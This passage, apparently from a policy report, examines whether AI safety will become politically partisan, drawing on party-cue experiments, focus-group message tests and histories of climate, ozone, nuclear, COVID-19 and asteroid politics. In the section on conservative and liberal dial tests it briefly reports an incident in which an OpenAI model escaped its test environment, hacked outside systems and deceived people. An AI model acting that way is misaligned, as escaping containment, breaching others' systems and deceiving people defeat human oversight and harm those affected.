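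In Cohen's welfare experiment, too, students of all political leanings preferred the generous plan to the strict one if Republicans supported it, by 4.94 to 3.70. Conservatives such as Josh Hawley may therefore be useful allies for AI safety out of proportion to their numbers, because people don't generally expect Republicans to want more regulation of business.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot was less able to change people's minds about economic policy if they had first read a warning that such systems favoured the opposing party. Officials who call AI safety researchers left-wing may likewise make those researchers less persuasive to Republicans, without answering their arguments.

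In a study published in PNAS in 2022, Alexandra Flores and colleagues asked 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States about policies for managing COVID-19, varying who had proposed each policy. In every country, people on the left and right supported a policy more when their own side's politicians proposed it than when the other side's did. The United States wasn't unusually polarised. Proposals from nonpartisan experts, or from politicians of both sides together, had broader support.

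This supports advocates who want experts and cross-party groups to speak for AI safety. But Flores and colleagues could present their experts as nonpartisan, and participants had little reason to doubt it. The best-known AI experts work for companies that would gain or lose from regulation, or take money from donors whom one party distrusts, so they would first have to persuade the public that they are neutral.

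### Why a leader might prefer a divided public

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model to examine whether politicians, besides taking sides, might want to divide the public. A leader in the model needs majority support to enact a policy and can spend resources to change public opinion. Changing a few minds takes few resources, but the amount needed rises steeply with the number of people. The leader also knows that circumstances may change and make the opposite policy more attractive. The leader tries to get whichever policy they prefer at the time while spending as little as possible on persuasion, now and later.

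Suppose the leader and 60% of the public support AI safeguards, but there is an even chance that the leader will want to abandon them next year to compete with China. The cost of moving opinion is the square of the number of points moved, so moving it ten points costs 100 units. Getting the preferred policy is worth 400 units a year. In the model, the leader decides if the public is tied, so 50% support is enough. The leader can start moving opinion now, or wait until next year and move it only if necessary.

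| Support for safeguards after this year's persuasion | Cost this year | Expected cost next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no persuasion) | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| About 57% | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 55% | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The cheapest plan is for the leader to spend money reducing support to about 57%. This weakens a majority that currently agrees with the leader, but a smaller majority will be easier to overturn. When Kunievsky extends the model over many years, the leader's best plan never moves opinion away from an even split, and usually moves it closer.

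Lower persuasion costs would lead the leader to erode larger majorities. At the original cost, moving opinion by 20 points takes all 400 units that the policy is worth, so the leader has no reason to move it further and would leave 75% support for safeguards alone. If AI cut the cost to a quarter, moving opinion by up to 40 points would be worthwhile, and the leader would start to erode that majority too.

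Competition between leaders can reverse this result. If two leaders with opposite aims alternate in office, an even split makes it easy for each to undo the other's policies. A leader might therefore try to raise support for a policy to 70%, because a rival would gain nothing by spending 400 units to lower it again. This protection also depends on the price of persuasion. At a tenth of the original price, the rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations, rivals move opinion back towards an even split when persuasion becomes cheap enough.

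The model shows that a leader could benefit from division without any dislike of the other side, but it isn't evidence that any leader thinks this way. It contains no data, and it assumes that the person in office can move opinion while the opposition and the press do nothing. Kunievsky also defines polarisation as an even split in public opinion rather than a gap between the parties. If half of Democrats and half of Republicans supported AI safeguards, the public would be as polarised as possible by this definition, yet the parties wouldn't disagree. The model is therefore better at explaining why leaders might avoid a lasting consensus on AI than why they would make AI a partisan issue.

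### Voters who do not follow their leaders

In the opposite account, voters already have their own interests and values, and parties take positions to attract them. If this is right, a party gap on AI could appear without any cues from party leaders, because Democrats worry more about inequality and Republicans worry more about China.

Leeper and Slothuus (2016) surveyed the same people before and during the campaign for Denmark's referendum on joining a new European institution. Party supporters who learned their party's position adopted it if it matched their general attitude to the European Union, or if they had mixed feelings about the Union, but resisted it if it conflicted with what they already believed. So Cohen's students may have followed their parties so closely partly because they had no prior opinion of the plan.

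People also rely less on party cues when they have clear information about a policy, according to experiments reported in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026). Encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. People who want AI safeguards would probably do better to explain what a law requires than to ask voters to put party aside.

American opinion on AI regulation fits the voter-led account better than the leader-led one, because most Republicans want more regulation than Trump does. Dean Ball, lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico in May 2026 that most Republican voters "are not buying" the argument for no regulation.

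Republicans also don't seem to be applying a general dislike of regulation to AI. A poll published by the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress (2025) asked people whether they worried more about too much or too little government regulation of business. Among Democrats, 65% worried more about too little, while 61% of Republicans worried more about too much. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation. Demand Progress campaigns for AI regulation, but it asked similar questions about both subjects, so its preferences don't easily explain the contrast.

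The Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland gave survey respondents background information and arguments for and against each AI policy before they decided. Majorities of both parties still supported government regulation, according to Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation*.

Party cues seem more likely to have shaped attitudes toward the AI industry. The Washington Times reports that Democrats and Republicans had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024, but that by 2026 Republicans had become more positive and Democrats much more negative. Between those years, Trump returned to office and allied himself with technology executives. Voters may be adopting their leaders' views of the companies while keeping their own views on whether companies need rules. Democrats may also have changed their minds because of what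 the companies did, such as supporting Trump.

### Party and candidate experiments on AI

No good experiment has yet tested whether party leaders can change what voters believe about extinction from AI. A useful one would give people the same warning and the same proposed law, vary whether Trump, leading Democrats, both or neither are said to support them, and measure belief in the danger separately from support for the law. Separate measures would show whether a leader's position had made people less afraid or only less willing to regulate.

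The closest evidence comes from an experiment in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, for which Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. They assigned the party and position at random, then asked whether the position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

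Trump and Harris voters both rewarded candidates who supported liability for harm to children. Trump voters nationally were fairly neutral on limiting state laws, but their views differed by state. In the 17 most Republican states, they penalised Republican candidates who wanted to limit state laws, while in the most Democratic states they favoured such candidates. Republicans may value state laws more when their own party writes them, which would reflect political interest rather than loyalty to Trump.

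The institute had campaigned against federal pre-emption, so it had a stake in the result. People are also bad at predicting what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone acknowledge. More importantly, the question left out Trump's support for limits on state laws. Many Republicans who disliked the idea might have accepted it if they had known he supported it.

### Testing messages on conservatives and liberals

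Toscano and Stone also removed the speakers' names from five public statements about AI and asked voters whether they agreed. This should show what people think of an argument when they have no party cue.

| Speaker, whose name voters did not see | Main claim | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI builders must use moral judgement and respect life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against ordinary workers and for a powerful elite | 44% |
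| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Spreading AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The ranking partly depends on which quotations the institute picked. Hardly anyone would argue against moral judgement and respect for life, whereas Andreessen's statement goes further than many supporters of AI would. None of the statements was about extinction.

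The research firm Engagious tested messages about catastrophe in focus groups in July and August 2026. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women met in separate groups and used dials to record their reactions as they listened to scripts. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) concludes that one sequence worked with all four groups. The sequence begins with harms that people already see, such as lost jobs and damage to children, then moves to recent incidents, then to catastrophe, and finally to specific laws.

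The first version of the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Engagious then replaced them with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and deceived people. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. After hearing about it, conservatives also found catastrophe plausible.

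A real event may work better than a famous name because it gives people less reason to ask whose side the speaker is on. The test can't establish this, since Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people stupid with one that it dehumanises them. Engagious doesn't name a sponsor or give the number of participants, and focus groups are usually too small to represent the public. The rival script, which promised rapid gains in health and prosperity, did badly, but its arguments were weak and the industry may have better ones.

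In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, an emergency off switch and tighter controls on chip exports. Advocates could therefore win support for some safeguards without convincing anyone that AI might cause extinction, though people who don't expect a catastrophe may be less willing to accept rules that require them to give something up.

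Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. Solution aversion would predict this preference, which suggests that a remedy's description matters as well as its content. Liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked, but most of them wanted a binding international agreement.

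## How earlier dangers became partisan or stayed out of party politics

Democrats and Republicans worried about global warming almost equally in 1990. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) found that by 2010 it divided them more than any other national problem Gallup asked about. Yet the Senate approved a treaty to protect the ozone layer with no opposing votes, and Congress has supported the search for dangerous asteroids since the 1990s with little argument. Experiments on party cues and unpopular remedies suggest reasons for the difference, but can't show which matter most outside the laboratory. The histories of five dangers, and of one law on preparing for catastrophes in general, allow a rougher test. The useful facts in each case are who would have paid for the remedy, which politicians warned of the danger, how easily people could see it, and how opinion and votes then changed.

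### Climate change

Republicans were among the first American leaders to promise action on the climate. Both parties still supported climate policy in the 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*. The summer of 1988 brought drought, heatwaves and fires in Yellowstone National Park, and the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress he was 99% certain that the world was warming. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with the "White House effect" (E&E News, *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*). Soon after he took office, a State Department paper warned that "the costs of inaction will be too high" (published with other declassified documents in Wampler 2015, *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s*).

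Bush signed the United Nations climate convention in June 1992, and the Senate consented in October. In his *Statement on Signing the Instrument of Ratification* (1992), Bush called the United States the first industrialised nation to ratify the convention. But it set no binding limits on emissions. Officials had written in a 1989 memo, described by the National Security Archive (2026), that "protecting the climate per se is not our objective." They wanted to protect people and the economy from the effects of a changing climate, and to take into account the cost of doing so.

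That cost would have fallen on energy, manufacturing and transport at once, and Wampler reports that Bush's administration retreated as business opposition grew. Senators of both parties had accepted the goal in 1992, but in 1997 the Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a treaty that exempted poorer countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Negotiators were then preparing the Kyoto Protocol, which would require rich countries to cut their emissions.

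Voters had not yet divided. Since 1997 Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin, and the table gives the share who said they had already begun. The figures for 2001 and 2010 come from *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011), those for 1997, 2008 and 2016 from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

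| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | 34 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

Over the whole period, Democrats moved up 30 points and Republicans moved down 20, but between 2001 and 2010 Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats. The parties also diverged on the cause of warming, with the share blaming human pollution rising from 72% in 2001 to 90% in 2026 among Democrats and falling from 52% to 28% among Republicans. In a 2026 Pew survey covered in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change.

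Other environmental worries became partisan too. Guber combined people's worry about six problems, including toxic waste and polluted drinking water, into a scale from 0 to 18. In 1990 a liberal Democrat scored about one point higher than a conservative Republican of the same age, income, education, race and sex. The difference was two points in 2000 and four and a half in 2010. But Republicans still worry far more about pollution close to home than about climate change. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 38% of Republicans worried a great deal about their drinking water and 6% about climate change, according to UPI (2026).

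Members of Congress divided over the environment before their voters did, which fits the theory that voters learn from leaders. Dunlap and colleagues trace the scores that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has given members for their votes since 1970. Republicans at first scored only modestly lower than Democrats, but by 2015 they were voting against the group's position almost unanimously.

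The partisan gap over global warming was wider among Americans who said they understood the issue very well, which disappointed people who hoped education would close it. McCright and Dunlap found that 79% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans in this group thought global warming had begun. Among those who claimed less understanding, the figures were 62% and 44%. People who follow politics closely may also be readier to say they understand the climate, so the gap could have widened because they knew more about the parties' positions rather than the science.

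Researchers disagree about which leaders did most to divide the public. McCright and Dunlap emphasise a campaign that began in the early 1990s, when conservative foundations, think tanks and fossil-fuel companies promoted the few scientists who rejected the mainstream view of climate change. Journalists who wanted two sides to every story gave those scientists more space than their evidence deserved. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their leaders joined the campaign. Farrell (2015), in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, used a computer to analyse 40,785 texts that organisations opposed to climate action produced from 1993 to 2013. Some themes, such as the claim that the climate changes in natural cycles, became more prominent among groups with corporate money (World Economic Forum, 2015).

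Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give Democratic politicians a larger role in explaining Republican scepticism about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with an automated analysis of news coverage and found that this scepticism rose and fell with messages from politicians, especially Democrats. On this account, Republicans who kept seeing Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, warn about the climate learned to see it as the other party's cause. An experiment with 3,000 Americans gave further evidence that such messages could cause a backlash.

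Both explanations may be right. Democrats talk most about the climate when they are trying to pass a law, which is also when companies have most reason to fight one. Polls over time therefore can't easily separate the effects of dislike of Gore, dislike of a carbon price and industry's campaign. The texts Farrell studied show what the organisations wrote, but not whether voters believed it. A general distrust of science is a weaker explanation. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate doubt among conservatives but made no difference to their doubts about evolution.

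Local industry as well as party has influenced votes on climate policy in Congress. When the House passed a limit on greenhouse gas emissions in 2009, more than one in six Democrats voted against it, many of them from places that depended on coal and heavy industry, and the bill did not pass the Senate. In 2022 Democrats passed a large package of clean-energy subsidies without any Republican votes. Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave the UN climate convention that George H. W. Bush had signed.

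Britain's parties agreed on climate change for longer. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, took up the issue in the late 1980s, and in 2008 only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act, which set binding emissions targets. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Her party had helped maintain the agreement for 17 years, through several changes of prime minister, but the agreement broke down when the targets began to require expensive changes.

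### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, could destroy it. Many American consumers stopped buying CFC sprays, and regulators banned most of them in 1978. Interest then faded until 1985, when British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

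Ronald Reagan's cabinet disagreed about whether to seek a strong treaty. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted one, but Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and the White House budget office questioned the science and the cost to industry. Reagan overruled the objectors in 1987. Wampler's documents also show a practical motive for a treaty. Government lawyers expected the courts to force the EPA to restrict CFCs anyway, which would have burdened American companies but not their foreign competitors. A treaty would restrict both. DuPont, the largest producer, had endorsed international limits in 1986 and was well placed to sell the substitutes.

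The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*), after a two-minute debate (Los Angeles Times, *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*). Unlike the climate convention, the treaty placed a real constraint on an industry. Countries agreed to freeze production of CFCs, cut it by 20% by 1994 and by another 30% by 1999.

Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, explains the contrast with Kyoto by comparing each treaty's costs and benefits for the United States. By official estimates, the ozone treaty would bring Americans about $3.6 trillion in benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. Sunstein concludes that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if it had acted alone. For Kyoto, he cites an estimate of $12 billion in American benefits and $325 billion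 in costs. The lawyer Daniel Magraw objected that the two problems differ too much for this comparison and that such calculations are unreliable. The calculations also did not settle the matter in 1987, when the president had to end the dispute in his cabinet. But the gap is too wide for any plausible correction to close, and it helps explain why so few senators wanted to fight the ozone treaty.

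Some conservatives did oppose the phase-out of CFCs later. In 1995 Tom DeLay, one of the most powerful Republicans in the House, introduced a bill to repeal it, which failed. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, written for a free-market think tank, Lieberman argued that scientists had greatly exaggerated the harm from ozone loss and that the treaty had cost too much. These arguments resembled those against climate policy, but by then manufacturers had invested in substitutes and had little reason to pay for a campaign. Lieberman also pointed out that the Montreal Protocol covered one class of chemicals, while Kyoto concerned a by-product of all fossil fuels.

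In September 2022 the US Senate approved an amendment to the ozone treaty by 69 votes to 27, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many air conditioners and do little harm to ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Twenty-one Republicans voted for this climate measure, although the Senate had just divided along party lines over clean energy. American manufacturers, who had newer chemicals to sell, also supported it. A treaty addressing a danger that divides the public can still win a two-thirds majority when the affected industry stands to gain from the remedy.

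### Nuclear weapons

Reagan and his critics agreed that nuclear war must be avoided but disagreed about whether building more weapons made it less likely. Reagan told Congress in 1984 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," and few Democrats would have objected.

The freeze campaign began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 as many as a million people demonstrated in New York. Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, sponsored a freeze resolution in the Senate, and voters approved the idea in most of the states that held referendums that year. In polls, about seven in ten Americans supported a freeze, but support fell sharply when pollsters mentioned that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up ahead.

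The House narrowly rejected a nuclear weapons freeze in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 to 149, with 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans in favour. The Senate defeated the proposal that October. Reagan argued that a freeze could increase the danger by preserving a Soviet advantage and removing any reason for the Soviet Union to negotiate. Many people on each side sincerely thought the other was making war more likely. Cost does not explain the party split, because a freeze would have saved money.

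In late 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block so much sunlight that crops would fail across much of the world. They called this nuclear winter. Sagan described it in a popular Sunday magazine before the technical paper appeared, and used it to argue for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. Conservative writers accused him of presenting politics as science. The Pentagon accepted in 1985 that the effect was possible, but concluded that it strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider estimated a milder cooling. Many people who disliked Sagan's conclusion treated this ordinary scientific correction as proof that he had invented the danger. Scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would be.

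Treaties fared much better than the freeze once Reagan negotiated them himself. In May 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve his agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev to destroy a whole class of missiles. That September, two years after Chernobyl, it voted 97 to 0 to approve agreements on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 731*). Few senators could accuse Reagan of being soft on the Soviet Union, and a duty to tell other countries about an accident didn't threaten any country's security.

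The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left thousands of nuclear weapons in a country that could barely pay its soldiers. Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, proposed using up to $400 million from the defence budget to help secure and destroy the weapons. An earlier aid plan had just failed because politicians feared sending money to Moscow during a recession. Nunn and Lugar presented theirs as defence, and the Senate passed it by 86 to 8. The Nunn-Lugar programme required very little sacrifice from Americans, and it went on to deactivate more than 7,000 warheads that were aimed at them.

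Republican support for arms control later declined. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with only four Republicans voting for it. In 2010 it approved a new treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons by 71 to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor and 26 against. British parties had divided even more sharply over nuclear weapons in the 1980s. The Labour Party promised in 1983 to give up the country's nuclear weapons whether or not other countries did the same, lost the election heavily, and dropped the policy by the end of the decade.

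### COVID-19

COVID-19 was the most visible danger in this group and the one that divided Americans fastest. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, was one of the first members of Congress to raise the alarm, in January 2020, and Trump restricted travel from China at the end of that month. But *Elusive consensus* (Green et al., 2020) found that Democrats in Congress soon tweeted about the virus more often than Republicans did. Democrats emphasised public health and workers, while Republicans emphasised China and businesses. The difference in language peaked in mid-February, a month before most states ordered any closures.

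The public followed within weeks. In mid-March, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans told Pew that the virus was a major threat to the health of the population. By July, as deaths mounted, those figures had risen to 85% and 46%, and the gap between the parties had grown from 26 points to 39 in four months. The gap on climate change took more than a decade to grow that wide.

Behaviour also differed by party. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used location data from about 15 million smartphones a day to measure how much people reduced their travel and their visits to shops and other non-essential places. People in counties that voted for Trump in 2016 distanced 14% less between March and May 2020 than people in counties that voted for Hillary Clinton. The virus reached large, mostly Democratic cities first, so closures disrupted many Republican areas before people there knew anyone who was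 ill. But a county's vote predicted distancing better than its case numbers, population density or income, and the difference persisted under stay-at-home orders.

Both parties in Congress, meanwhile, still supported relief spending in 2020. In March the Senate passed a package of about $2 trillion by 96 to 0. It sent money to businesses and households in every state and left the cost to future taxpayers. Politicians fought over closures and mask rules, which immediately burdened identifiable people. Another relief package, of about $900 billion, passed with support from both parties that December, but no Republican voted for Biden's package in March 2021.

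The partisan split over vaccines is harder to explain by party cues alone. Trump's administration had paid for the vaccines' rapid development, and he wanted credit for them. Yet by the autumn of 2021, about nine in ten Democrats had received a vaccine, compared with only six in ten Republicans. When Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama that August, some of his supporters booed. Jacob Wallace and colleagues later studied registered voters in Florida and Ohio and found that, after every adult could get a vaccine, the excess death rate (deaths above the number expected in normal times) was 43% higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

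Canada's experience suggests that leaders still mattered at the start. Merkley and colleagues examined what members of Parliament wrote on Twitter in the spring of 2020 and found none who played down the pandemic. In surveys, supporters of the main parties took it about equally seriously. Canadians later argued over vaccine mandates, and early in 2022 truck drivers blockaded central Ottawa, so the early agreement did not extend to every later measure.

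In the United States, the dispute has weakened trust in scientists, who would issue the next warning. A Pew survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025 found that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The Spokesman-Review reported that the gap was far wider than before the pandemic because Republicans had lost confidence while Democrats had hardly changed.

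Republicans and Democrats now tend to support different measures against another pandemic. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that had proved quickest to produce, and in January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization. Democrats objected to both. But in May 2025 Trump also ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadlier. Many Republicans suspect that such research in Wuhan caused the Covid-19 pandemic.

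The parties' positions on this research used to be less clear. Barack Obama's administration paused funding for some of it in 2014, and Trump's first administration lifted the pause in 2017. Someone who wants to prevent an engineered pandemic could agree with Republicans about risky laboratories and with Democrats about vaccines. Advocates can still find allies in both parties, but they now have to look for them separately for each measure.

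### Asteroids

In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter and leave dark scars, some larger than the Earth. Congress was already pressing NASA to look for objects that might hit our planet, and in 1998 the agency set out to find 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. A 2005 law extended the search to those at least 140 metres wide. Dana Rohrabacher, a conservative California Republican who rejected the scientific consensus on climate change, sponsored the law and named it after George Brown, a Democrat. NASA missed the law's 2020 deadline by a wide margin, but neither party made an issue of it.

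In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. The mission cost roughly $325 million, or a dollar per American. No industry makes money from asteroid impacts, and searching for asteroids doesn't require anyone to change how they live. The work also creates contracts for aerospace companies.

Low cost alone doesn't explain why asteroid detection has stayed out of party politics. Satellites that monitor the climate are also cheap relative to the federal budget, yet in a 2018 Pew survey, 78% of Democrats and only 44% of Republicans said monitoring the climate should be a top priority for NASA. People's reactions seem to depend more on what they expect to have to do about a discovery than on the price of making it. Climate measurements strengthen the case for expensive laws, whereas finding an asteroid leads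 at most to another space mission.

Planetary defence might also become a political issue if a large asteroid were heading for the Earth. Early in 2025 astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 3%, before better measurements ruled it out. The possible impact points stretched from the Pacific to South Asia. A failed attempt to deflect such an object could move the impact from one country to another, and governments would disagree about who should bear that risk. Sagan worried in the 1990s that the ability to deflect asteroids could be used as a weapon. Planetary defence has stayed out of politics partly because nobody has yet had to decide who should bear the risk of a deflection. It also concerns one of the smallest of these risks, since Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century.

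### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In June 2022, Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risks as a whole. LegiScan lists Democrats Gary Peters of Michigan and Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Republican John Cornyn of Texas as co-sponsors. One Democrat and one Republican backed a matching bill in the House.

The bill required the president to set up a committee of officials from across the government and send Congress a detailed assessment of the risks, according to a summary from the news organisation ProPublica. Officials would also have to plan how to keep people alive and supplied if a catastrophe disabled normal services, then test the plan in an exercise. The bill did not restrict companies, raise taxes or impose requirements on citizens.

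The bill never received its own vote in the full Senate. In December Congress put a revised version into the annual defence act, which gave much of the work to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Legislators often add small measures to this act because it passes every year. It authorised about $858 billion in spending, so one can infer almost nothing from a senator's vote for it about their views on catastrophic risks such as supervolcanoes. Adding the measure to the defence act helped its sponsors avoid party conflict, but it also kept the measure from getting much public attention.

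RAND published the required assessment in October 2024, about ten months after it was due. Portman had retired from the Senate by then, and no equally prominent Republican replaced him as the law's champion. In 2025 Trump said he wanted to phase out FEMA and leave more disaster work to the states, while Democrats defended the agency. The law had met no opposition, but much of its planning depended on FEMA, which the parties were now fighting over for unrelated reasons.

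### What separates the cases

| Danger | Who would pay for the remedy | Who raised the alarm | How visible the danger was | How the parties moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Fossil-fuel companies, their workers and most consumers | Scientists and leaders of both parties | Gradual, and hard to distinguish from ordinary weather | Gap of 4 points in 1997 and 54 in 2026 |
| Ozone loss | A few chemical companies, which had substitutes to sell | Scientists, then Reagan's officials | Invisible, but linked to skin cancer | Treaty passed 83–0 |
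| Nuclear war | For a freeze, perhaps national security; for Nunn-Lugar, the defence budget | Peace campaigners; for Nunn-Lugar, a senator from each party | Easy to imagine | Split over the freeze; Nunn-Lugar passed 86–8 |
| COVID-19 | Businesses, workers and parents, immediately | Scientists and some members of both parties | Obvious, but in some places before others | Gap of 26 points in March 2020 and 39 in July |
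| Asteroids | Taxpayers, about a dollar each for the test mission | Astronomers | Rare, and visible mainly through telescopes | No lasting dispute |
| Catastrophes in general | Taxpayers, very little | Senators of both parties | Abstract | Passed inside a defence bill |

Of the factors in the table, the burden of the remedy best distinguishes the dangers that became partisan from those that did not. Parties agreed when the remedy was cheap, when the affected industry could profit from it, or when it mainly constrained someone else. They divided when it threatened large industries or daily life, or when, as with the freeze, many conservatives thought it threatened national security. Which of these burdens a party objected to depended on the values it already held.

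The visibility of a danger explains much less about whether it becomes partisan. Nobody could see the ozone layer thinning, yet protecting it stayed largely out of party politics, while COVID-19 became partisan even though millions of people saw relatives or neighbours fall ill. Some advocates of AI safeguards expect a frightening accident to unite the public. The pandemic suggests that this unity could last only a few weeks and end when someone proposes new rules.

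Early support from a party's leaders does little to keep an issue nonpartisan in the long run either. Bush's promises did not keep Republicans committed to climate action, and Trump's role in developing vaccines did not persuade many of his voters to take them. Unexpected supporters seem to help most when a decision is being made, as when Reagan, who disliked both regulation and the Soviet Union, asked the Senate to approve treaties on ozone and missiles.

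Timing may instead explain why some of these dangers became partisan and others did not. The ozone treaty, the missile treaty and Nunn-Lugar date from 1987 to 1991, when the parties were less polarised on almost everything, while the worst divisions over the climate and COVID-19 came later. But timing probably isn't the whole explanation, because the House split over the nuclear freeze in 1983 and the Senate approved the amendment on hydrofluorocarbons in 2022. Even so, a treaty as demanding as the Montreal Protocol would probably meet more resistance today.

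Six cases are too few to show which explanation is right. Four factors that are each either present or absent can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example here. All six cases are also mainly American, and they influenced one another. Officials modelled the climate convention on the ozone treaties, and many Republicans who distrusted climate scientists were ready to distrust epidemiologists.

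The pattern looks clearer in hindsight than it was, because it is easy to call a remedy costly once people have fought over it. By late 1992, a Republican president had signed a climate treaty, the Senate had consented to it, and polls showed almost no gap between the parties. A careful observer might well have predicted that climate change would stay out of party politics, as ozone depletion had.

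## What lawmakers and elections have shown since 2023

By early December 2026, several states had passed safety rules for the most powerful AI systems, but Congress had not, although members of both parties had proposed some. Biden imposed rules on AI companies by executive order, and Trump used the same power to fight the states' rules. AI has divided lawmakers less along party lines than climate change has. Democrats have vetoed and weakened AI laws, and some Republicans have defended the states' right to pass them. The parties have also found it much easier to block proposals together than to pass them.

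### Biden's order and California's veto

Congress never voted on Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Its strictest rule made companies report any model they trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Biden based the rule on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and some Republicans called this an abuse of emergency power. Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

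Some of Biden's policy outlived the order. The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up in the Commerce Department, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that three Republicans and three Democrats later proposed giving the centre a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year. Legislators in California and in the House also adopted the order's threshold of 10^26 calculations. Few voters had heard of the office or the threshold, so Republicans could keep them without seeming to endorse Biden.

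California's first attempt at a safety law, SB 1047, failed even though Democrats controlled every stage of the process. Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, keep the ability to shut them down, and guard against the models helping to cause mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Opposition then grew, and in August each chamber approved the final version by about three votes to one, with Democrats casting most of the votes in favour.

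Some of the bill's most prominent opponents were also Democrats, including former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump, supported it. Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them.

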